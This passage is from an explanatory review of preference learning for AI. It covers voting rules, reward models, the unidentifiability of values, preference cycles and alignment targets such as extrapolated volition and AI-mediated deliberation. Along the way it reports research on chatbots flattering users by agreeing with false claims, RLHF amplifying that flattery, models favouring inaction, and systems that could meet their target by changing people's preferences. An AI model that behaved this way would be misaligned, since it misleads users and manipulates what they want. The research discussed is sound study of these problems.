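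Without C, A would have won. Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C might be a clumsier paraphrase of B, and its presence raises B's score because B beats it five times. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. An answer's score can then depend on how many paraphrases of it happened to be in the dataset. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, though the developer still has to decide what counts as similar.

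The way developers record the votes also matters. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice from each pair before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. Two developers could therefore train on the same five people's votes and teach their models to favour different answers.

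Annotators who know how the scoring works also have a reason to lie. If A's three supporters pretend to rank A > C > B, A still wins six comparisons, but C wins five and B only four, so A comes first.

Putting B first may be right. Nobody ranks B last, while two people rank A last, and the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings do not show. Suppose the three who rank A first rate A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other two rate B, C and A at 10, 5 and 0. B's ratings total 47 and A's total 30. If the three instead rate A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the two rate B, C and A at 10, 9 and 8, the rankings stay the same, but A gets 46 and B gets 23. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

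The paper gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. A reward model trained on users' choices learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out. This saves most students a small annoyance, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

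The result is more reassuring about random mistakes. If annotators' errors follow the same pattern for every answer, the reward model still ranks the answers by average satisfaction. The ranking can be wrong when annotators are influenced in ways that favour some answers over others.

One such influence is the instructions annotators receive. Anthropic asked them to choose the more helpful answer in one part of its dataset and the less harmful one in the other, but a reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction behind each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 4% of the time, and one trained on both parts did so 25% of the time. A distributional reward model, which gives each answer a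 range of scores, reduced this to 13% when answers were judged by the bottom of their range. It was about as accurate as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness (66% against 68%).

Asking each annotator for more than one comparison could also help. With only one per person, a developer cannot tell an indifferent group from a divided one. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator and how common each is. The developer could then choose openly between pleasing the majority and avoiding strong objections.

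### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can work out what a person wants from their behaviour alone, however closely it is studied. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly the actions observed.

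Consider an annotator who always picks the more confident of two answers, even when it is wrong. Here are three explanations:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Confident answers | Picks the answer they want more |
| Hesitant answers | Picks the answer they want less |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the more confident answer out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same choice every time, and so does the one most people would give, that the annotator wants accurate answers and mistakes confidence for accuracy. Observing the annotator for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking would not help either, because the reply "I want accurate answers" is just more behaviour to explain.

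Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the facts equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. By this measure, the three explanations in the table are about as simple as any can be. If a program already reproduces the annotator's choices, one more line is enough to add that the annotator wants whatever the program picks. A realistic explanation would also have to include how strongly confidence sways the annotator, and on which subjects.

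Favouring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. For any explanation of someone's behaviour, there is another of almost the same length in which their values are reversed and they act against them.

Only part of the argument is proved. The claims about the table's explanations and about reversed values hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this by pointing to how many biases people have and how much those biases vary. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation remains.

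Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Some are easy to defend, such as the assumption that Hosking and colleagues' annotators did not want to miss any errors, since they had been told to look for them.

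These assumptions still differ from most scientific ones. When rival explanations all predict the same behaviour, no failed prediction can show that an assumption is wrong. People have to defend their assumptions by argument, and they do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

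Information about how someone reaches a decision could narrow the possibilities. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his manner that she will. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer might be able to read her reasoning in the code, but nobody can yet do this with a human brain.

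Later research has tested how much the assumptions matter. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that a neural network that tried to learn people's biases from data inferred their goals less accurately than a fixed, slightly wrong model of rational choice, even when the researchers supplied some of the true goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming rationality can be worse than ignoring the data, but that a correct model of someone's errors provides extra information about what they want. For example, someone who panics only when a loss is large reveals which losses they consider large. Whether a fixed assumption about human error helps or harms can therefore depend on how accurate it is.

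The choice of assumption also limits what a system can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still working out what is best for them. An observer who assumes only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average can infer the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. To learn more, the observer has to assume more about the mistakes, for example that serious ones are less frequent than minor ones, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

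### How common cycles are in real data

These proofs don't show how often cycles occur among real annotators. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured this for AI-generated graphic design. Panels of five professional designers compared four images for each prompt, judging them by nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. The majority's preferences contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would have produced cycles on 21%. The rate was clearly below chance for only four of the nine criteria.

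No individual designer's choices formed a cycle in the published data. But the designers kept comparing images until they had settled on a ranking, which probably removed some contradictions.

Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to random sets of four items and five people from older datasets. They found majority cycles in 6% of cases for the quality of AI-generated photographs, 11% for types of sushi and 15% for films. Some of these cycles probably arose by chance because there were only five judges.

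The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common taste and do not form factions. The data support the first claim better than the second. If a panel splits into two camps and everyone within a camp agrees, the majority always follows the larger camp's ranking, so majority preferences do not form a cycle.

No one seems to have measured cycles in people's choices between chatbot answers, where a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many preference datasets contain only two answers per request, and a cycle needs at least three. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers per request for InstructGPT, but a ranking cannot record a cycle in one person's preferences.

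Some of the more dramatic figures do not measure people's preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge, but the "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and length of output. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used data that its researchers had made cyclic by judging different pairs on different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another.

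Judge models also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a key cause is the order in which a model sees the two answers. For the stronger judges, showing each pair in both orders reduced cycles more than choosing the order at random. Researchers measuring cycles in people's preferences would need to take the same precaution. They would also need several annotators to compare every pair in a set of three or more answers, and to repeat some comparisons to distinguish real cycles from wavering.

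## Human biases that reappear in trained models

Language models learn from what people write and from what annotators approve of, so a model's faults may reflect people's. If a chatbot flatters its users, perhaps annotators liked being flattered. But a model's habits can also come from the training method, the developer's instructions or the format of a test. The evidence that a model's fault reflects a human one is strongest when people show the same tendency on the same questions, and when the tendency appears or grows in the model during the stage of training that used human judgements. The tendency should also persist when the questions are reworded.

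### A preference for doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The first study used 285 people from a representative American sample. It covered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, used reworded dilemmas and everyday quarrels from Reddit.

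Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models given moral dilemmas endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias, and people often have it too. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, for example by staying in a hated job that helps many people.

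The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose your roommate has a crisis while you are in an important meeting. If you answer "no" to "Do you leave to help?", you should answer "yes" to "Do you stay rather than help?" On the Reddit dilemmas, reversing the question this way shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People barely show this bias, so the models probably didn't copy it from them.

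To find the source of chatbots' biases towards inaction and answering "no", Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, the chatbot, and Centaur, which had been trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed these biases strongly. They conclude that both probably come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. But they tested only one family of models, and fine-tuning includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that annotators' choices caused the biases.

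The annotators' moral views may still be sound. People can reasonably prefer a chatbot that hesitates to tell a stranger to quit a job or report an employer after hearing one side of the story. Training may have extended that caution to questions where it makes no sense. If so, a chatbot's answers would reflect what people want from a chatbot and would be poor evidence of how they judge dilemmas themselves. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study consistent with this explanation. The researchers recommend simulating people with models that have had no chatbot training, or with models like Centaur.

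### Language models and the Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the Moral Machine website's dilemmas into text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. Most of the models broadly agreed with people about sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences were often stronger. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that fewer people would die, which suggests that it misread the dilemmas rather than valued smaller groups more.

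The test format may explain some of these results. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They write that previous conclusions about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, for every pair among 50 characters. As precautions, they used four wordings, both orders and random labels. The answers still contained cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

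The researchers showed that no single ranking with random errors could produce these patterns. They suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself, which it may have absorbed from authors and annotators with different values. They estimate the effective number of rankings as

k = exp(−Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ),

where πᵢ is the share of choices that follow ranking i. Two rankings used equally often give 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. The figure was 2.6 for people's answers, 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, and between 1.9 and 4.9 for the other models. The human figure pools many individuals, so it may only reflect disagreement between them.

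A model that needs several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B, a small model, needed 4.9 rankings when asked which of two American cities has more people. That question doesn't involve values, so the model was probably guessing by several rules of thumb.

### Flattery and annotators' choices

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them when it should not. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for the cause in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference dataset. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, then tested which features predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.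 Annotators also favoured truthful answers. The annotators in this dataset played the user, so an answer that agreed with the user often agreed with the annotator.

The same researchers also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it convincingly. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves, their errors came from a lack of knowledge rather than pride, and more information might have prevented them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false agreement higher than the correction in 45% of the hardest cases.

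*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. A judge model rated how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The gaps below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

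| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. That seems right for two of the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for invalid moral claims is larger than the gap for valid factual ones. Its voters are real users judging replies to their own messages, and they may dislike hearing that they behaved badly. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

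Annotators can also teach flattery without meaning to. If most users' claims are valid, people will rightly prefer answers that agree, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in itself. The fault here is in how the model generalises from people's choices. Some flattery also arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

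### How RLHF amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the data can become a strong one in the trained model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the same idealised form of RLHF as Halpern and colleagues, in which β is how hard the developer optimises.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before this training, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time when β is 5 and 65% when β is 10. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree just 7% of the time when β is 10. A model that rarely agrees with false claims before training is therefore much less likely to become a flatterer.

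The researchers also work out when annotators' choices produce such a gap in scores. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correction. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average of

ln(p / (1 − p))

over all such pairs is above zero. Preferring agreement in most pairs isn't enough. If 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs but only 1% do in the tenth, the average is about −0.09 and corrections score higher.

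Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, flattery tended to increase on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and decrease where corrections did. RLHF can therefore reduce flattery on some prompts while increasing it on others.

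Shapira and colleagues suspect that annotators reward agreement partly because they share the user's mistake. If so, flattery should be worse when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, but they have not tested this. They propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim by just enough to stop training from increasing flattery. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and the annotators' bias would remain in the data.

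### Reward models that contradict their labels

Reward models don't learn all the labels they are trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open reward model, whose training data included the 160,800 labelled pairs in Anthropic's dataset, with an earlier version not trained on those pairs. The earlier version scored the annotator's choice higher in 57% of pairs, and the later one did so in 74%. The later version still contradicted 26% of the labels, including 8% that the earlier version had matched.

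The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It found no difference in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the annotator 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model had also agreed with the annotator, but only 34% of the time when both had disagreed.

Many of the contradicted labels may therefore be mistakes, or choices between answers that hardly differed. Revel and colleagues read the pairs and found many in which the two answers were indistinguishable. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also apply the same narrow standard of helpfulness, one that misses something the annotators cared about. Asking the annotators again would help decide between these explanations, but that was not possible in the audit.

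A 26% failure rate also sounds worse than it is. If 73% of people prefer A to B, a perfect reward model will score A higher and contradict the other 27%. Wu's experiment with reversed labels also showed that a reward model can rank answers fairly well despite many wrong labels. But some of the contradictions are clearly errors by the reward model. When the researchers had a language model change the tone of some answers but not their meaning, the reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%.

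### The coherence of models' own choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences were surprisingly consistent, given how inconsistent their training data is. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three events formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and a single scale of values predicted most choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports similar results for seven newer models. A single ranking per topic predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, though the paper also found a gap between those rankings and the models' behaviour.

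Most random pairs of events are probably easy to rank, and people also rank easy pairs consistently. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used closer comparisons. For each statement, a language model wrote six variants, three with less and three with more of some property that affects the statement's value. Models tested on 100 of these sets were less coherent than *Utility Engineering* had suggested, and reasoning before answering affected coherence more than model size did.

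The way models are questioned also affects whether they act on the values they state. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose an action in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. The researchers ranked the values by each method and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

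When the largest Llama 3.1 model had to choose a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When models could also give such answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models gave so many that little remained to rank, so this last result doesn't show that the models acted against their values. A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference, as it can with people choosing between kidney patients.

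### Correcting people or settling their conflicts

A model could become more consistent than its annotators by correcting their errors, ignoring influences that they themselves consider irrelevant. It could also become more consistent by picking a side wherever their judgments conflict. Tests of coherence cannot distinguish the two, because a model that always favours the same side passes whether or not it has corrected an error.

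RLHF can amplify a majority preference. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will give A about 95% of the time when β, the weight on reward relative to the KL penalty, is 3. The model's answers become more uniform than the annotators' choices, even though training hasn't shown that the minority's view is mistaken.

*Utility Engineering* found that more capable models have more similar values. This counts against the idea that each model breaks ties at random, though models trained on similar data could also share the same errors. But models trained under the same specification still diverge on hard cases. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. If so, a model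 may avoid a human bias only because the unbiased answer is common in text.

A better test is to take a preference that people show in forced choices but reject when given the chance, and check whether a model has learned the preference or the rejection. In the Moral Machine experiment, people forced to choose tended to save women over men. But nearly all people prefer equal treatment when it is an option. Takemoto found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favoured women more strongly than people did. If that result holds when the labels are changed, these models had exaggerated a bias that most people would want them to drop. However, Takemoto didn't give the models an equality option either, and a fair test would need to include one.

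## Alignment targets built from people's preferences

How much annotators' inconsistency matters depends on the role the developer wants them to play. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three such roles and finds that developers rarely say which one they intend.

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI wrote of its InstructGPT project that "we are aligning to our preferences", and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.
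- Evidence: annotators help the developer find something out. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people would find a joke offensive.
- Authority: annotators decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, one who departs from it has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule it. If annotators are providing evidence about a fact, disagreement means somebody is wrong, and an annotator who keeps changing their answer should be given less weight. If they are providing evidence about a community's opinion, the disagreement is itself the result, and the data should preserve a 60–40 split.

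Disagreement is normal among people who hold authority, and a fair procedure such as a majority vote can settle it. People can change their minds between elections without losing their vote, but a decision has little authority if the people who made it would have voted differently an hour later.

Developers create problems when they mix annotators' roles. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff cannot then present the results as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this could become "responsibility laundering", in which the company appears to hand over responsibility it has kept. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question: the designers' own judgement for style, the community's opinion for offensiveness, knowledgeable annotators for facts, and a representative group for political controversies. Someone must still decide how much weight to give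 each result, and Coyne accepts that this decision raises the question of roles again.

### Five tests

A target built from preferences should pass five tests if an AI system is to pursue it.

1. It stays the same when the developer asks people again.
2. It does not depend on wording that leaves the meaning unchanged.
3. It contains no cycles.
4. It gives an answer, or at least a way of reaching one, where people disagree.
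5. The AI system cannot easily change it.

The first three are conditions of coherence. The last matters because training rewards a system for meeting its target, and the system can do this by changing the target.

### Keeping only stable answers

The most direct remedy for unstable answers is to leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers repeat some items, reword others, and give full weight only to answers that pass these checks.

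Filtering seems to change the result as well as reduce the noise, since 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped after it. The kidney studies give a reason to expect this, because Keswani and colleagues found less stable answers among people who took more features into account. Suppose Ana always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest, while Ben weighs waiting time against dependents and years of life gained. Ana will pass any test of stability, but Ben will waver on close cases, and a filter may remove him because he considers more of the things that matter.

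The link with the number of features may be partly artificial, because someone who answers at random will also seem to weight every feature similarly. A filter would therefore remove some careless people along with some thoughtful ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the annotators' role. If they are there to provide evidence about a fact, the developer can reasonably ignore the unreliable ones. If they are supposed to represent the public, removing Ben leaves him unrepresented. The developer could keep Ben and drop only his unstable answers, but those are concentrated in the hard cases. The reward model would then learn mostly from easy cases and have to extrapolate to the hard ones.

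Filtering passes the first test by construction, and the second if the developer also checks rewordings. It doesn't resolve disagreement between people with firm views, whose majority preferences can still form a cycle. It also doesn't protect against manipulation, because someone a chatbot has thoroughly persuaded will give very stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering produces better reward models.

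For people who seem to weigh many considerations on purpose, Keswani and colleagues suggest the gentler option of following their current preferences but showing them where they contradicted themselves. Each person can then decide whether the contradiction was a mistake.

### Juries and personal models

Other proposals preserve the disagreement between people's preferences. A developer can use a distributional reward model to see that people are divided, but not to decide what to do about it. A maximal lottery settles some of these cases by chance.

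Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022. As Coyne describes it, the system models every annotator in a dataset, and the developer specifies which people or groups should determine the verdict and in what proportions. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset would call a certain comment toxic, a jury of nine women and three men would be expected to vote 62.5% for "toxic", and a jury of three women and nine men 47.5%. Under majority rule, only the first jury would be expected to label the comment toxic.

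Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can please every user, so somebody has to choose whose judgements it follows. In an ordinary classifier, this choice is hidden because it depends on who happened to label the data. Coyne says jury learning gives annotators authority. That seems right only if the developer picks the jury by a fair rule. A developer who tries several juries and keeps the one with the most convenient verdicts is still applying its own judgement.

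Personalisation avoids the need to choose a jury by giving each user a system that follows their preferences. This works for matters that affect only the user, such as the length of an answer. It doesn't settle who should get the only available kidney, or whether a chatbot should help one user harm another.

Juries and personal models both depend on each person having a view to represent. But undecided people who answer at random can produce the same even split as people with firm, opposing views, and the system will then show a division that doesn't exist. The personal models in the kidney study made far more errors for people whose answers were unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising.

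Even an accurate model of a person's preferences goes out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation targets the preferences a system has already inferred, so a system that sticks closely to them will fit users less and less well as they and their society change. Updating the model more often would help, but it would also give the system more opportunities to benefit from changing the user.

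### What people would want after reflection

Some researchers would rather align AI with the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought for longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind, written for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. It starts by distinguishing what someone chooses from what they want. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what he would choose if he knew better.

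The AI would predict what people would want if they had more knowledge, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes these improved versions share.

Extrapolation could also correct faults in people's values. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because it violates Fred's own standards.

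Yudkowsky recognises that the prediction can fail to produce a clear answer. A volition is "muddled" if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. It has "spread" if nobody can predict what it would be, and it is "distant" if the present person would struggle to understand it. The method considers how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

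Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, proposed a more detailed way of resolving conflicts among a person's preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a system that collects "partial preferences", simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to how the person was picturing the situation. The system sorts these by level, with preferences about the world at the bottom and preferences about preferences above them. It then combines them from the top down, revising its method after each level, until it has a single scale of value for every possible history of the world.

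Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette, wants to be healthy, and wishes that cravings didn't influence how they live. The system would consider the wish about cravings first and use it to discount the desire for the cigarette. A system that only observed the person smoking might instead give that desire more weight.

The resulting utility function contains no cycles, because it is a single scale. But people's higher-level preferences can conflict too, and someone must decide how to weigh them. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) says it is up to people to build the right assumptions and method of synthesis into the system. The proposal therefore still depends on the assumptions that Armstrong's own theorem requires, but it puts them where others can examine them.

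### Whether the end point depends on the path

Reflection gives a usable target only if it leads to a definite result. A person who reads the case for animal rights before taking up farming may end up with different convictions than if they had farmed first. Yudkowsky also raises this problem when he imagines Fred, who comes from an island that has never heard of AI. After years of education, different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

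Yudkowsky replies with precautions. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait. It should require much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent a particular disaster. If our distant future selves would probably greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

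These precautions limit the damage, but the target then provides no guidance on questions where reflection leads people to different conclusions, and developers need guidance most on those questions. Waiting can also do harm, as when a hospital postpones deciding which of two patients should get a kidney and both go without one in the meantime.

Armstrong's approach suggests another reply. It aims for what the Future of Life Institute describes as an "adequate" utility function, which allows for more than one acceptable result. If ten paths lead to ten moral outlooks the person could live with, any of them might be acceptable. But if some paths lead to outlooks the person would now find abhorrent, the reply fails, and the system needs a standard for rejecting them.

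Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people extrapolating what others would want. In his view, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are poor at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". Current chatbots also predict people imperfectly, so the same warning seems to apply to them.

### What happens when people deliberate

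Nobody can run Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but people do sometimes change their minds by deliberating together. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe public consultations in which American doctors, patients and advocates discussed the rules for allocating kidneys. The process took 20 years and produced a ten-variable formula that medical staff and patient groups widely praised.

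Research has found that citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss an issue, sometimes bring opinions together and sometimes polarise them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI mediator could help people agree. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five British participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

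1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from those predicted rankings.
4. The participants rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

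Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained but non-professional human mediators 56% of the time. To measure changes in opinion, the researchers subtracted the minority's share of each group from the majority's, so a group split 80–20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred switching from the minority to the majority. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator, the score didn't change.

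The researchers then ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, but with different members and arguments, so the assembly was a modest test of whether path dependence would move their opinions in different directions. On five questions, the groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three of these questions, which concerned national pride, the minimum wage and net-zero emissions. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

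Opinions tended to move together, but the public was still almost evenly split on asylum after the discussions. All the groups also had the same mediator. The researchers found no significant link between the way its statements leaned and the side that gained support, but it could still have influenced people in subtler ways. They measured opinions immediately after each session, and the assembly had none of the expert testimony that a real one would include. The experiment therefore shows what an hour of mediated discussion does, but not what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

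People may endorse a group statement without sharing its values. Tessler and colleagues note that some may accept it as a fair account of a disagreement. Such a statement could still be useful to a developer, because it gives a divided group something to act on. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 29%, in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them 36%.

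The result also depends on the voting rule. An earlier version of the machine used several, from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. The people who build a mediator choose the rule, and so decide how much a minority can change the outcome.

Later work has raised doubts about who would take part and what the machine is built to do. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A target based on such deliberations would then underrepresent the sceptics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation, in which people reason freely and need not reach consensus.

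Participants also have to read, write and come back, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the main obstacle to holding such discussions on a large scale. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This method resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation and has the same main weakness. If people have not reflected, nobody can tell whether their representatives reached the conclusions the people would have reached themselves.

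### Preferences that an AI system can change

A mediator trained to win approval can succeed by describing what people already think or by changing it. The same is true of any system that serves human preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard training uses a fixed function R to score everything the system does. The paper replaces R with R_θ, where θ represents the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

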